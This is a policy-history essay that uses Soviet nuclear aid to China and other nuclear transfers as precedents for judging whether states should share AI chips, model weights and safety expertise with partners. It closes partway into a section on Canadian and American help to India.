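# When technology shared with an ally strengthens a rival: nuclear precedents for AI

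## The supplier's decision and the technologies involved

States share advanced technology with their partners, and sometimes a partner becomes a rival and keeps what it received. In the best-known case, the Soviet Union helped China towards an atomic bomb in the 1950s, the two fell out, and China tested its bomb in 1964 as an adversary of both Moscow and Washington. Governments that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of decision when a friendly state asks for advanced chips, AI models, or help in making AI systems safe. The supplier is the state, or its firms, providing the technology, and the recipient is the partner state, or its firms, receiving it. A break is the point at which the two stop cooperating, whichever of them changed course.

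The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that suppliers typically offer nuclear aid to "buy" cooperation. The United States supported Iran's civilian nuclear programme from 1957 to 1979, partly to strengthen the alliance and partly to influence Iranian policy on oil prices. It delivered a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells", which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The reactor remained in Iran after the 1979 revolution ended the alliance, and between 1988 and 1992 Iran used fuel pellets irradiated in it for covert experiments in extracting plutonium.

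Washington gives similar reasons for sharing AI chips. In July 2026 it loosened export controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes that began in February against Iran, which Washington had cultivated as an ally fifty years earlier. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the official notice also mentioned trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

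### Nuclear basics

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so that the reaction can sustain itself. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Neither occurs naturally in a form ready for a bomb, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) identifies the lack of such material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

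Enrichment is one route to bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3.5 and 5 per cent for a typical power reactor, and to 90 per cent or more for weapon-grade material. The two forms have very similar chemical properties, so separating them is slow and expensive. An enrichment plant often needs several thousand centrifuges, according to the teaching site EU Non-Proliferation eLearning. An operator can reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel to make bomb material instead.

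The other route starts in a reactor, where uranium fuel absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. This is easier chemistry than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium. Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that some experts think a beginner could make one with less.

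"Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military ends, and it describes research reactors as well as enrichment plants. A research reactor supplies neutrons for experiments and medicine, but these also turn uranium into plutonium. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied. Training can be dual-use too. Fuhrmann points to North Korean scientists who learned from the Soviet Union, and South African scientists who learned from the United States, under civilian programmes that ended up helping weapons work.

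Scholars disagree about how much weight to give such modest help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially when they also faced security threats. He found the effect even for training and research reactors. The correlation does not establish how far aid makes states want the bomb and how far states that already want it seek aid. The title of *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) suggests the opposite, but that study covers only electricity from reactors and the building of reactors for that purpose, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, in a discussion summarised by Carnegie (2010), argued that help with a power reactor is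 much less dangerous than what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: fissile material, weapon designs, or the technology for enrichment or reprocessing.

A bomb design specifies how to bring fissile material together fast enough. A gun-type weapon drives two pieces of highly enriched uranium together at high speed, while an implosion weapon uses explosives to squeeze a sphere of uranium or plutonium evenly from all sides. A design can spare the recipient years of calculation and failed trials, but it doesn't supply the fissile material. China detonated its implosion device without a uranium core in November 1963, two months before its enrichment plant produced any highly enriched uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). An account of Chinese exports on Iran Watch reports that China later gave Pakistan the complete design of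 a tested weapon, then weapon-grade uranium to go in it, and then help with centrifuges so that Pakistan could make its own.

### What an AI transfer consists of

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training and running the most advanced models takes many AI chips, which are processors specialised for this arithmetic. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips. A supplier can share the chips, the data centres that house them, the weights, remote access to a model that stays in the supplier's country, or expertise in keeping such systems under control.

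The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to export up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. A data centre supplies the chips with power, cooling and network connections, and its operator decides who may use them. All the chips would be in Qatar, but Qatar would initially control only QAI's.

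Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards. Public cases of a supplier giving a leading closed model's weights to a partner government are hard to find. The familiar way for weights to cross borders is publication. Meta has released the weights of several models for anyone to download, which gives them to rivals and allies at the same time. Weights also go, less visibly, to any foreign data centre that runs the model. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) describes the worry that physical access would make it easier for a host state to steal them, and notes that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information.

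With remote access, the recipient uses a model or chips over a network while the supplier or a data-centre operator keeps them. A government can cut off this access quickly. In mid-June 2026 the US government blocked two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over safety concerns. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the government restored access for some "trusted" American firms after two weeks. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes the return of global access once the controls were lifted. The block also affected American customers, so it did not arise from a dispute with a partner.

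Safety know-how covers methods for testing, securing, monitoring and correcting AI systems, and experience in applying them. Much of that experience is tacit knowledge, which people gain by working beside experts and cannot get from documents. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds up such skill by testing models from American companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to the newest ones. Without access, its staff could not examine those models, but they would keep the skills they already have.

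### Three different harms

Objections to a transfer often run together harms that have different causes and different remedies.

The recipient may become a rival, as China did to the Soviet Union and Iran did to the United States. The risk to the supplier depends on whether relations break down and how much the recipient can still do afterwards without help (its retained capability).

The technology may also leak to a third party while relations between supplier and recipient are excellent, with or without the recipient government's consent. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology abroad. Carnegie reports that his transfers to North Korea appear to have had some official backing, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. Fear of leakage also prompted the US rule of November 2026 that requires licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia,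 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under an American arms embargo, but the commerce secretary judged that they carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

A recipient can also stay friendly and keep the technology to itself, but use it in a way the supplier never wanted. India used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 nuclear test without changing sides. Winter-Levy lists misuse by authoritarian governments among the risks of sharing AI even with ostensibly friendly states.

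A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing about another. The Qatar agreement sets security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance. Those terms address leakage, which Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) also gives as the fear behind the earlier American ban on large chip exports to the Gulf. They would do much less if the Qatari government began to side with a rival of the United States, because the monitoring depends on that government's cooperation.

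### The questions an assessor asks

Someone who has to judge a proposed transfer can take the questions in this order:

1. What does the recipient actually get? "AI cooperation" may mean hardware, a file, a network connection or a training course, and it matters who operates the equipment and on whose territory.
2. What would survive a break? Spare parts, software updates, replacement chips and visiting engineers all stop at that point.
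3. How likely is a break, over the period in which the technology still matters?
4. What would refusal bring? The recipient may go without, build its own, or turn to the supplier's rival, and the last of these can cause the very change of sides that the supplier fears.
5. Which conditions would reduce the retained capability or the chance of a break, and which only look reassuring on paper?
6. How would the supplier stop? It needs leverage, which is the power to influence the recipient by threatening to withhold something it still needs, and it needs to know when it will run out.

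If the partner would keep almost none of the shared capability after a break with the supplier, the supplier hardly needs to consider how likely a break is. If the partner would keep all of it, the supplier is betting on the partner's conduct for decades.

Governments do not reliably assess whether a technology could contribute to proliferation before they approve it. In 2012 American regulators licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might be easier to hide than centrifuges. Acton found that the executive branch had ignored the question of proliferation and that the licensing agency had treated it as somebody else's job. Among those with detailed knowledge of the process, only the company seeking the licence had assessed the danger. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

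### Where the comparison is weak

Fissile material is scarce, and nobody can copy it. The IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), a tally by independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material at the start of 2025. States without nuclear weapons had roughly four tonnes of the highly enriched uranium, all of it under international inspection. Inspection works because mass is conserved. Outside a reactor, the uranium-235 that enters a plant must equal what leaves it as product and waste, so a shortfall warns inspectors that some may have been diverted. Inspectors cannot account for AI model weights this way, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. A recipient that promises to delete its copy cannot easily prove it has done so, and no quantity of weights or chips corresponds to the 25 kilograms of uranium-235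 in highly enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

Chips, by contrast, are countable objects that someone has to manufacture, so the nuclear precedents fit them better. Acton describes how the European consortium Urenco supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so that the operator can enrich uranium without learning the classified design. Buyers of AI chips are in a similar position, since owning a chip does not teach them to make one. The arrangement restrains only honest customers, however, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built centrifuges using technology illicitly acquired from Urenco. Chips also become outdated far faster than plutonium decays. Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A recipient cut off from new chips would still have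 working machines but would fall steadily further behind those who can still buy.

A more basic disagreement is whether AI resembles a weapon at all. Winter-Levy reports the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than the atomic bomb, and that its effect on national power depends on how widely an economy adopts it over decades. People who hold this view think denying a partner any particular chip or model achieves little. Those who want tight control tend to expect abrupt breakthroughs, after which even a short lead would be decisive. The nuclear record cannot settle this disagreement, because a bomb either works or does not, and a state gains most of the deterrent value of nuclear weapons from a small number of them.

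The last difference is who makes the decisions. Nuclear technology began as a military programme, and states still own, license or subsidise most of it. Private firms develop AI and sell it to hospitals, banks and schools as well as to ministries. Freifeld reports that the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 can now buy AI chips without a licence, as can Amazon, Apple and xAI for their operations in the UAE. A supplier government is therefore usually deciding whether to allow a private company's sale, while domestic companies press it to act quickly. Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long it took to get licences for its partnership with G42, even after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment.

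## Soviet nuclear aid to China, 1954 to 1964

When China asked Moscow for nuclear help in 1954, the Communist Party leadership decided how to respond, with no Soviet companies pressing for export licences. By 1957 the decisions were largely Nikita Khrushchev's. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, reconstruct them from Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. In their account, Khrushchev increased the aid when he needed political support from Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, and cut it back once his own position was secure and Mao's conduct had begun to alarm him.

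Stalin had been willing to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but not to help it build its own. When Mao's deputy Liu Shaoqi asked to tour Soviet nuclear sites in 1949, Stalin refused, and Liu's delegation watched an educational film instead.

### The aid grows, 1954 to 1957

Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, while he was still competing to succeed Stalin, who had died the year before. Mao told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons as well as atomic energy and hoped for Soviet help. Surprised, Khrushchev replied that China should put its money into economic growth, since Soviet weapons already protected it. But he wanted to strengthen his ties with Mao, so he then offered a very small research reactor for training and physics.

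Mao wanted a weapon from the start. That same month he told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that China had just begun research on the atomic bomb. On 15 January 1955 a meeting of party leaders approved a weapons programme, and five weeks later the defence minister sent Mao a plan for it. Soviet officials almost certainly knew of China's aim. Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled in his memoirs that during the reactor's construction the Chinese said repeatedly that their main purpose was to learn how to extract material for a bomb. Moscow did not respond, and the work continued.

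The first agreement came in January 1955, when the Soviet Union and China agreed to prospect for uranium in China together. In April the Soviet Union agreed to build a heavy-water research reactor of up to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron, which accelerates particles for physics experiments. It also agreed to supply the fuel and train the staff. In August 1956 it agreed to help China build nuclear plants as well.

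China and the Soviet Union also joined nine other socialist states in March 1956 to found a nuclear research institute at Dubna, outside Moscow. China paid a fifth of the costs and the Soviet Union half. Chinese physicists worked there for years at a time and brought home tacit knowledge that no agreement listed. One of them, Zhou Guangzhao, valued the unrestrained debate at Dubna and how quickly its scientists absorbed new results from abroad. By the mid-1960s he was a deputy director of the theoretical division designing China's hydrogen bomb.

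Khrushchev was slower to share anything openly military. When China asked in August 1956 for comprehensive help with missiles, Moscow offered some training and university places for 50 students. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's advanced weapons research, was "very disappointed". China helped the Soviet party handle the crises in Poland and Hungary that October, and in March 1957 Moscow added two sample R-1 missiles, a Soviet version of the German V-2.

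The largest step followed a threat to Khrushchev's leadership. In June 1957 he defeated a group of senior colleagues who had tried to remove him. In early July he sent a member of the Politburo, Anastas Mikoyan, to ask for Mao's backing, and Mao gave it. China had also asked for help in developing new weapons, a request that Arkhipov had been unable to answer in June. On 22 July he told Nie that the Soviet government would help.

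On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help China build a complete atomic industry. It promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant needs as feed. It also promised sample missiles and help in designing a test site. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, adds that China was to receive a sample of a "layer-cake" bomb, a fission weapon with layers of fusion fuel to increase its yield. Almost all of this was sensitive nuclear assistance, as defined earlier, and none of it had a plausible civilian purpose in China in 1957.

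The need for Mao's support may not fully explain the aid. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*, describes a letter of April 1954, six months before Khrushchev's trip. In it, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and the responsible minister proposed giving China a reactor of up to five megawatts, a cyclotron and seven tonnes of heavy water. They wanted to match American nuclear cooperation with Western Europe. A second letter mentioned the uranium deposits in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Soviet scientists, cut off from Western colleagues since the start of the Cold War, were also eager to work with Chinese physicists who had trained abroad.

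Kurchatov and the minister noted that even the most powerful of the proposed equipment would produce at most five grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, producing eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA now treats as potentially enough for a bomb, would take more than four years of continuous operation. The modest reactor offer of 1954 therefore looks as much like a proposal that the nuclear ministry had thought through and Khrushchev found useful as like a concession to Mao.

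The letters do not show why Soviet policy changed in 1957. Moscow had stalled for most of a year over missiles, then agreed to help with a bomb within weeks of Mikoyan's visit. This timing supports Shen and Xia's account of Khrushchev's motive, but they still infer that motive from the order of events. Ichikawa dates the promise of a model bomb to 15 May 1957, before the June crisis, which would undermine their inference. The October date has better support, because Chinese records document the negotiations Nie's delegation held in Moscow that September and October.

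### What the Soviet specialists could share

The research reactor started up outside Beijing on 13 June 1958, and the Soviets formally handed it over on 27 September. (In one passage, Shen and Xia date the ceremony to 1957, but the newspaper report they cite is from September 1958.) At the start of 1958, some 60 railway wagons had brought R-2 missiles and their equipment. 103 specialists came to teach their use, and 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to operate them by July. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2. Qian Xuesen, the Chinese missile scientist, told the trainees that it was not advanced but would spare them detours.

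In the summer of 1958, a small group from Arzamas-16, the Soviet weapons laboratory, spent about six weeks explaining to the Chinese how an atomic bomb works. Evgeny Negin, the laboratory's deputy scientific director, lectured on the explosive charge, and a colleague covered the blast wave and critical mass, the amount of fissile material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Each was under orders to discuss only the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders had turned down a proposal to share a newer design.

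Similar limits applied elsewhere, and they were hard to follow. The commander of the Soviet rocket forces told one missile instructor to discuss only equipment that China already had, and to call Moscow when in doubt. A 1957 report to the party leadership described advisers who had no guidance and were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had read in newspapers. Nie concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead and have China copy its "third line or outdated equipment".

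In the military talks of autumn 1957, a Chinese officer, Wang Yi, told the Soviet side that the best alternative would be simply to supply a guided missile able to carry an atomic bomb, according to transcripts in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. China's leaders spoke increasingly of self-reliance, but their officials often preferred finished products.

Counts of the Soviet specialists vary because they cover different groups. Shen and Xia count 233 who worked on the design and construction of nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. Russian sources give 640 for the whole nuclear programme, and a former Chinese vice-minister recalled more than 1,000 in the ministry that ran it.

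Training is harder to measure. According to an interview with a former head of the Institute of Physics in Beijing and an internal history of its successor, the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when the Soviet adviser Evgeny Vorobyev arrived in May 1957 and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. This hundredfold rise is not credible if "physicist" means someone with full scientific training. A total of 6,000 staff is much more plausible, since in 1956 the party ordered the transfer of more than 3,000 new graduates, nearly 1,900 officials and technicians, and about 5,000 workers to atomic work.

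### The break, 1958 to 1960

On 23 August 1958, without consulting Moscow, China began shelling Jinmen, an island just off its coast held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The United States moved forces into the area, and Khrushchev promised China nuclear protection without knowing what it would do next. He told Mao that Taiwan was China's internal affair but that a war over it would involve the whole socialist bloc. The two governments were already arguing about Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a joint naval radio station.

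During the air fighting, an American-made Sidewinder, a new air-to-air missile, came down unexploded on Chinese territory. Soviet advisers asked to examine it. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said they were studying it themselves. They handed it over months later, badly reassembled and without the infrared sensor that guided it. The Soviet side never learned whether the Chinese had lost the sensor or kept it. Khrushchev angrily withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, which had a much longer range than the R-2, and resolved not to deliver the teaching bomb.

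For some months Khrushchev avoided telling China that he would not send the model bomb. In April 1958 he had assured Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the bomb would come quickly. Soviet officials then asked for a special storeroom, found fault with its security, and finally approved it. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them.

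In a letter of 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership refused to give China a sample nuclear weapon. It said that it was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain, and that the talks might collapse if the West learned China was getting the weapon. It proposed to reconsider in about two years. It argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, because China would need at least that long to produce fissile material and Soviet experts would meanwhile concentrate on helping it do so.

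Khrushchev refused China only part of the nuclear aid, withholding the bomb design but still helping with the fissile material, which is the harder of the two to obtain. Soviet specialists kept installing equipment at the enrichment plant in Lanzhou, in north-western China, until July 1960.

Shen and Xia think he meant the letter as a warning. Other military cooperation continued. A naval agreement of February 1959 remained in place, and in September Moscow sent six more specialists in defence technology. After a heated quarrel between the two leaderships in October 1959, Soviet officials began to delay or decline every Chinese request about the weapons programme and forbade specialists to supply key data. Moscow began to recall its specialists in June 1960, and by 23 August all the nuclear specialists had left, taking important blueprints with them.

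Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called Moscow's refusal to supply the teaching bomb a "blunder". He wrote in his memoirs that it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage. Chinese scientists finished the theoretical design of their bomb in March 1963, according to Zhang, but the Lanzhou plant produced no highly enriched uranium until January 1964. The lack of a teaching bomb therefore probably delayed the programme only slightly, which supports Brezhnev's first point.

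The loss of leverage is harder to judge, but Khrushchev gave up less of it in June 1959 than Brezhnev implied, because most of it had already gone. The promise of a bomb does seem to have won some diplomatic support. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* contrasts two Chinese documents. In December 1957, two months after the weapons agreement, China publicly supported a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests. In October 1960, after the specialists had gone, its foreign ministry told embassies that China could not accept Khrushchev's call for complete disarmament. But Arkhipov recalled that China did not reply when Moscow asked it to back a test ban in 1958, and that in 1959 it answered a question about proliferation by demanding the equipment it was owed. Mao also shelled Jinmen without giving Moscow notice, although the delivery was still pending.

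*Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009) ranks the Soviet refusal among the most important causes of the conflict between China and the Soviet Union. China later code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter of refusal, June 1959.

### What China held in August 1960

The 1950s agreements promised Soviet help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. A Chinese tally of September 1960 found that nine were complete. Sixteen had finished or nearly finished mechanical designs, and thirteen had all or nearly all of their equipment. Nine had to shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. These counts overlap, but the nine completed projects and the nine shut down were presumably separate, which would leave about twelve for China to finish by itself.

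An average over 30 projects is a poor guide, however, because a few of them mattered far more than the rest.

| Item | What China had by August 1960 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Both running near Beijing since 1958 | Little of importance to their operation |
| Trained people | About 260 with Soviet training in nuclear engineering and design, and others from Dubna | Whatever Moscow had forbidden specialists to discuss |
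| Missiles | R-2 missiles, manuals and trained crews | The newer Soviet types |
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | Main plant basically complete, with most equipment on site | The technology for making diffusion barriers, and help with starting up |
| Plutonium production | An excavated reactor site with some concrete in the ground | The reactor, and a decision on a reprocessing plant |
| Bomb design | Lectures on the 1951 Soviet bomb | The teaching model, its blueprints and any newer design |

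Lanzhou was the most valuable item on this list, and the missing barriers were its weak point. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method than the centrifuge. Pumps force uranium hexafluoride through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and pass through slightly more often. Because the two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 atomic mass units, one pass can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Even in theory, going from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 takes roughly 1,700 passes. Every stage needs barriers whose holes stay open and uniform while a corrosive gas flows through them.

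Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, examined the transfer item by item. Shen and Xia quote their finding that the Soviet Union passed on advanced technology for the heavy-water reactor but not for the diffusion plant or its barriers. However, Soviet participants remembered sending diffusion machines, and Ichikawa points out that a separator pictured in China's official history closely resembles a Soviet model. Both accounts can be true, because China seems to have received the machines without learning how to make the barriers, their most difficult part.

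### How China finished the work

In July 1959 Zhou Enlai told the officials in charge that China would "use our own hands and start from the very beginning", and he allowed eight years to build a bomb. The nuclear ministry cut back some projects to concentrate on the urgent ones, and in April 1960 it put uranium ahead of plutonium. It had little choice, because the uranium plant was nearly ready and only the foundation of the plutonium plant had been laid.

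The party then gave the ministry first claim on the country's resources. In July 1961 it transferred 86 senior scientific and industrial staff to the ministry, along with factory directors, physicians, a technical school and a team of experienced shaft miners. It also gave the ministry factories for making specialised instruments and classed all the ministry's freight as military transport. This was during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed industrial campaign, and many of the programme's staff still went hungry. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes much of the programme's success to Nie, who left technical decisions to the scientists and kept political campaigns away from them.

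Chinese engineers often had to restart projects because they had not mastered the technology when the Soviet specialists left. But some departing specialists left important documents with their Chinese colleagues. In July 1960 Zhou told officials to assign people to study with the Soviet experts who remained, to buy technical material from Western countries, and to acquire "through other means" what they could not buy. China also had fourteen months to prepare between the June 1959 letter and the last departure, and Soviet engineers continued to install equipment during that time.

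China first showed the capability it had retained in missiles. It launched its first short-range ballistic missile on 5 November 1960, less than three months after the Soviet nuclear specialists had left. The bomb took longer because China had to wait for the uranium. By September 1964 Zhou could offer Mao a choice of testing within weeks, testing the following spring, or holding off for strategic reasons. China exploded the bomb at Lop Nur, in its far west, on 16 October 1964.

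### Could China have tested in 1964 without Soviet help?

Shen and Xia argue that China could not have carried out a successful test in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements of the 1950s, and that no other country would have provided such aid. Khrushchev took the same view thirteen days before the explosion, when he told a visiting Japanese politician, Aiichiro Fujiyama, that China was able to set off a bomb because the Soviet Union had supplied the equipment and taught it how. He added that Moscow had kept no secrets from its ally, but Moscow's restrictions on its own specialists contradict this.

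China's official history of its nuclear industry, published in 1987, gives most of the credit to Chinese scientists working alone after inadequate and incomplete Soviet help. Ichikawa cites the Kurchatov letters to dispute this, but those are proposals, so they show what Soviet planners intended rather than what China received. The official history itself contains stronger evidence against its claim of self-reliance. It acknowledges that the Lanzhou plant, which supplied the uranium for the 1964 test, was basically complete when Soviet support stopped.

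Both sides of this argument cite the study by Liu and Liu. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites their conclusion that China was still on track for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet specialists left, and infers that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid. This does not follow, because the aid China received in the 1950s could be why the programme was on track in 1960. The essay also dates the Soviet departure to June 1959, more than a year too early, and so leaves out a year of Soviet work at Lanzhou.

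Liu and Liu give good reasons not to overstate the aid. They found that China had to solve problems of design, process, equipment and installation by itself to build its nuclear fuel element plant. It must have had to do much the same for the barriers. Soviet officials claimed that their aid saved China at least fifteen years, but nobody can check that figure.

The Soviet withdrawal delayed China's program by about four years at most. A supplementary agreement of September 1958 had set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the Soviet-aided projects, and Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium in January 1964. The delay caused by the withdrawal was probably shorter, because the original schedule was optimistic and China was in economic crisis. China still beat Zhou's eight-year forecast by three years.

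China's hydrogen bomb partly shows what the country could do without a supplier. China tested the principle on 28 December 1966, 26 months after its first atomic explosion, which Zhang calls the shortest interval among the first five nuclear states. Foreign knowledge was of little use and may have done harm. Chinese physicists spent about a year on the Soviet layer-cake design, which had reached them by a route that is still unclear, and concluded that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They later searched two decades of *Pravda* and the *New York Times* for clues and found one sentence, which mentioned a brilliant idea without describing it. Their success depended on their own theoretical work. But some of them had trained at Dubna, and in 1958 Soviet experts had helped design the Baotou plant that would make the fusion fuel.

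China seems to have needed Soviet aid to test a bomb as early as 1964, but it could probably have built one later without it. Mao had committed the state to a weapon before most of the help arrived, and he told colleagues in January 1955 that China could succeed even if it worked alone. Without Soviet help, enrichment would have taken the longest. In May 1965 Zhou boasted to military commanders that France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, would not have its own uranium-235 plant in production until 1969.

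### The 1969 border conflict

The Soviet Union had good reason to regret its nuclear aid to China. Zhou told the same commanders in 1965 that the Soviet Union belittled China's bomb in public but feared it in private. He also discussed the possibility of a massive US attack on China that the Soviet Union might join.

Since the split, China had worried about a Soviet attack on its nuclear sites. Soviet specialists had helped choose the locations and design the plants, so Moscow knew exactly where they were. The Nuclear Museum reports that China responded by building a secret centre for weapons design at Zitong, in the south-west, with many of its buildings underground. A supplier that helps build its partner's facilities still has detailed knowledge of them after a break.

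On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on the disputed island of Zhenbao, or Damansky, in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 men. Heavier fighting followed on 15 March, and in August the two armies clashed on the border of Xinjiang, the region that contains Lop Nur. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear installations. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. By then Zhou had met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and border talks began later that month.

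China's nuclear arsenal did not prevent the 1969 border fighting with the Soviet Union. China started the first clash against a far stronger opponent, and the Soviet Union openly hinted at nuclear strikes. But the arsenal had made such strikes riskier. In 1960 the Soviet Union could have destroyed the Chinese programme without fear of nuclear retaliation. By 1969 China had tested hydrogen bombs and had a small number of missiles and bombers that could reach cities in the Soviet Far East, so if a Soviet attack missed even a few weapons, China might have destroyed one of those cities. It is uncertain how much this risk influenced Soviet leaders, who also had to consider the American reaction and the prospect of a long war with a country of 800 million people.

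The Soviet Union kept large forces along the Chinese border for the next two decades and dissolved in 1991. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, describes China's arsenal as still expanding rapidly.

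## What other recipients did with nuclear help

Soviet aid to China is the standard cautionary example of sharing technology with a friend, and other examples are easy to find. But we can't estimate how often transfers fail from the failures alone, because they leave out the recipients that stayed friendly.

### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

A fairer set of cases would include every state that received a certain kind of help in a certain period, whatever it did afterwards. For each one, the assessor would record what arrived, what the recipient promised, what changed, and how many years passed before any harm. Each case should pair one supplier with one recipient, because a recipient can become the enemy of one supplier and stay on good terms with another. The assessor also has to follow each pair for a long time. Someone who reviewed American nuclear aid to Iran in 1977,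 after twenty years of it, would have recorded a success, two years before the revolution that made Iran an adversary of the United States.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) lists every state that received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000, counting a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it. The 12 recipients were China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Most readers will associate only some of these with a disaster for the supplier, which suggests the list is suitable for comparison.

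The list leaves out civilian aid, so it omits Canadian and American help to India and American help to Iran. Those two cases are worth describing in detail, along with Chinese help to Pakistan and a British sale of jet engines. All four went wrong, each in a different way, so they help explain how transfers can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### India and the meaning of "peaceful"

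In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor near Bombay, later known as CIRUS. The United States supplied about 21 tonnes of heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to inspect, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

The reactor started up in 1960, and Andersen (2011) dates India's first plant for separating plutonium from its fuel to 1964. India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. The next month the Indian prime minister authorised theoretical work on an underground nuclear explosion "for peaceful purposes", according to *Trilateral Nuclear Proliferation*, a monograph from IDSA, an Indian defence institute. American officials had predicted that India would speed up its nuclear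 work, and some suggested that the United States should consider helping. Soviet aid to China therefore contributed indirectly to a weapons effort in India, which had no part in the Soviet-Chinese deal.

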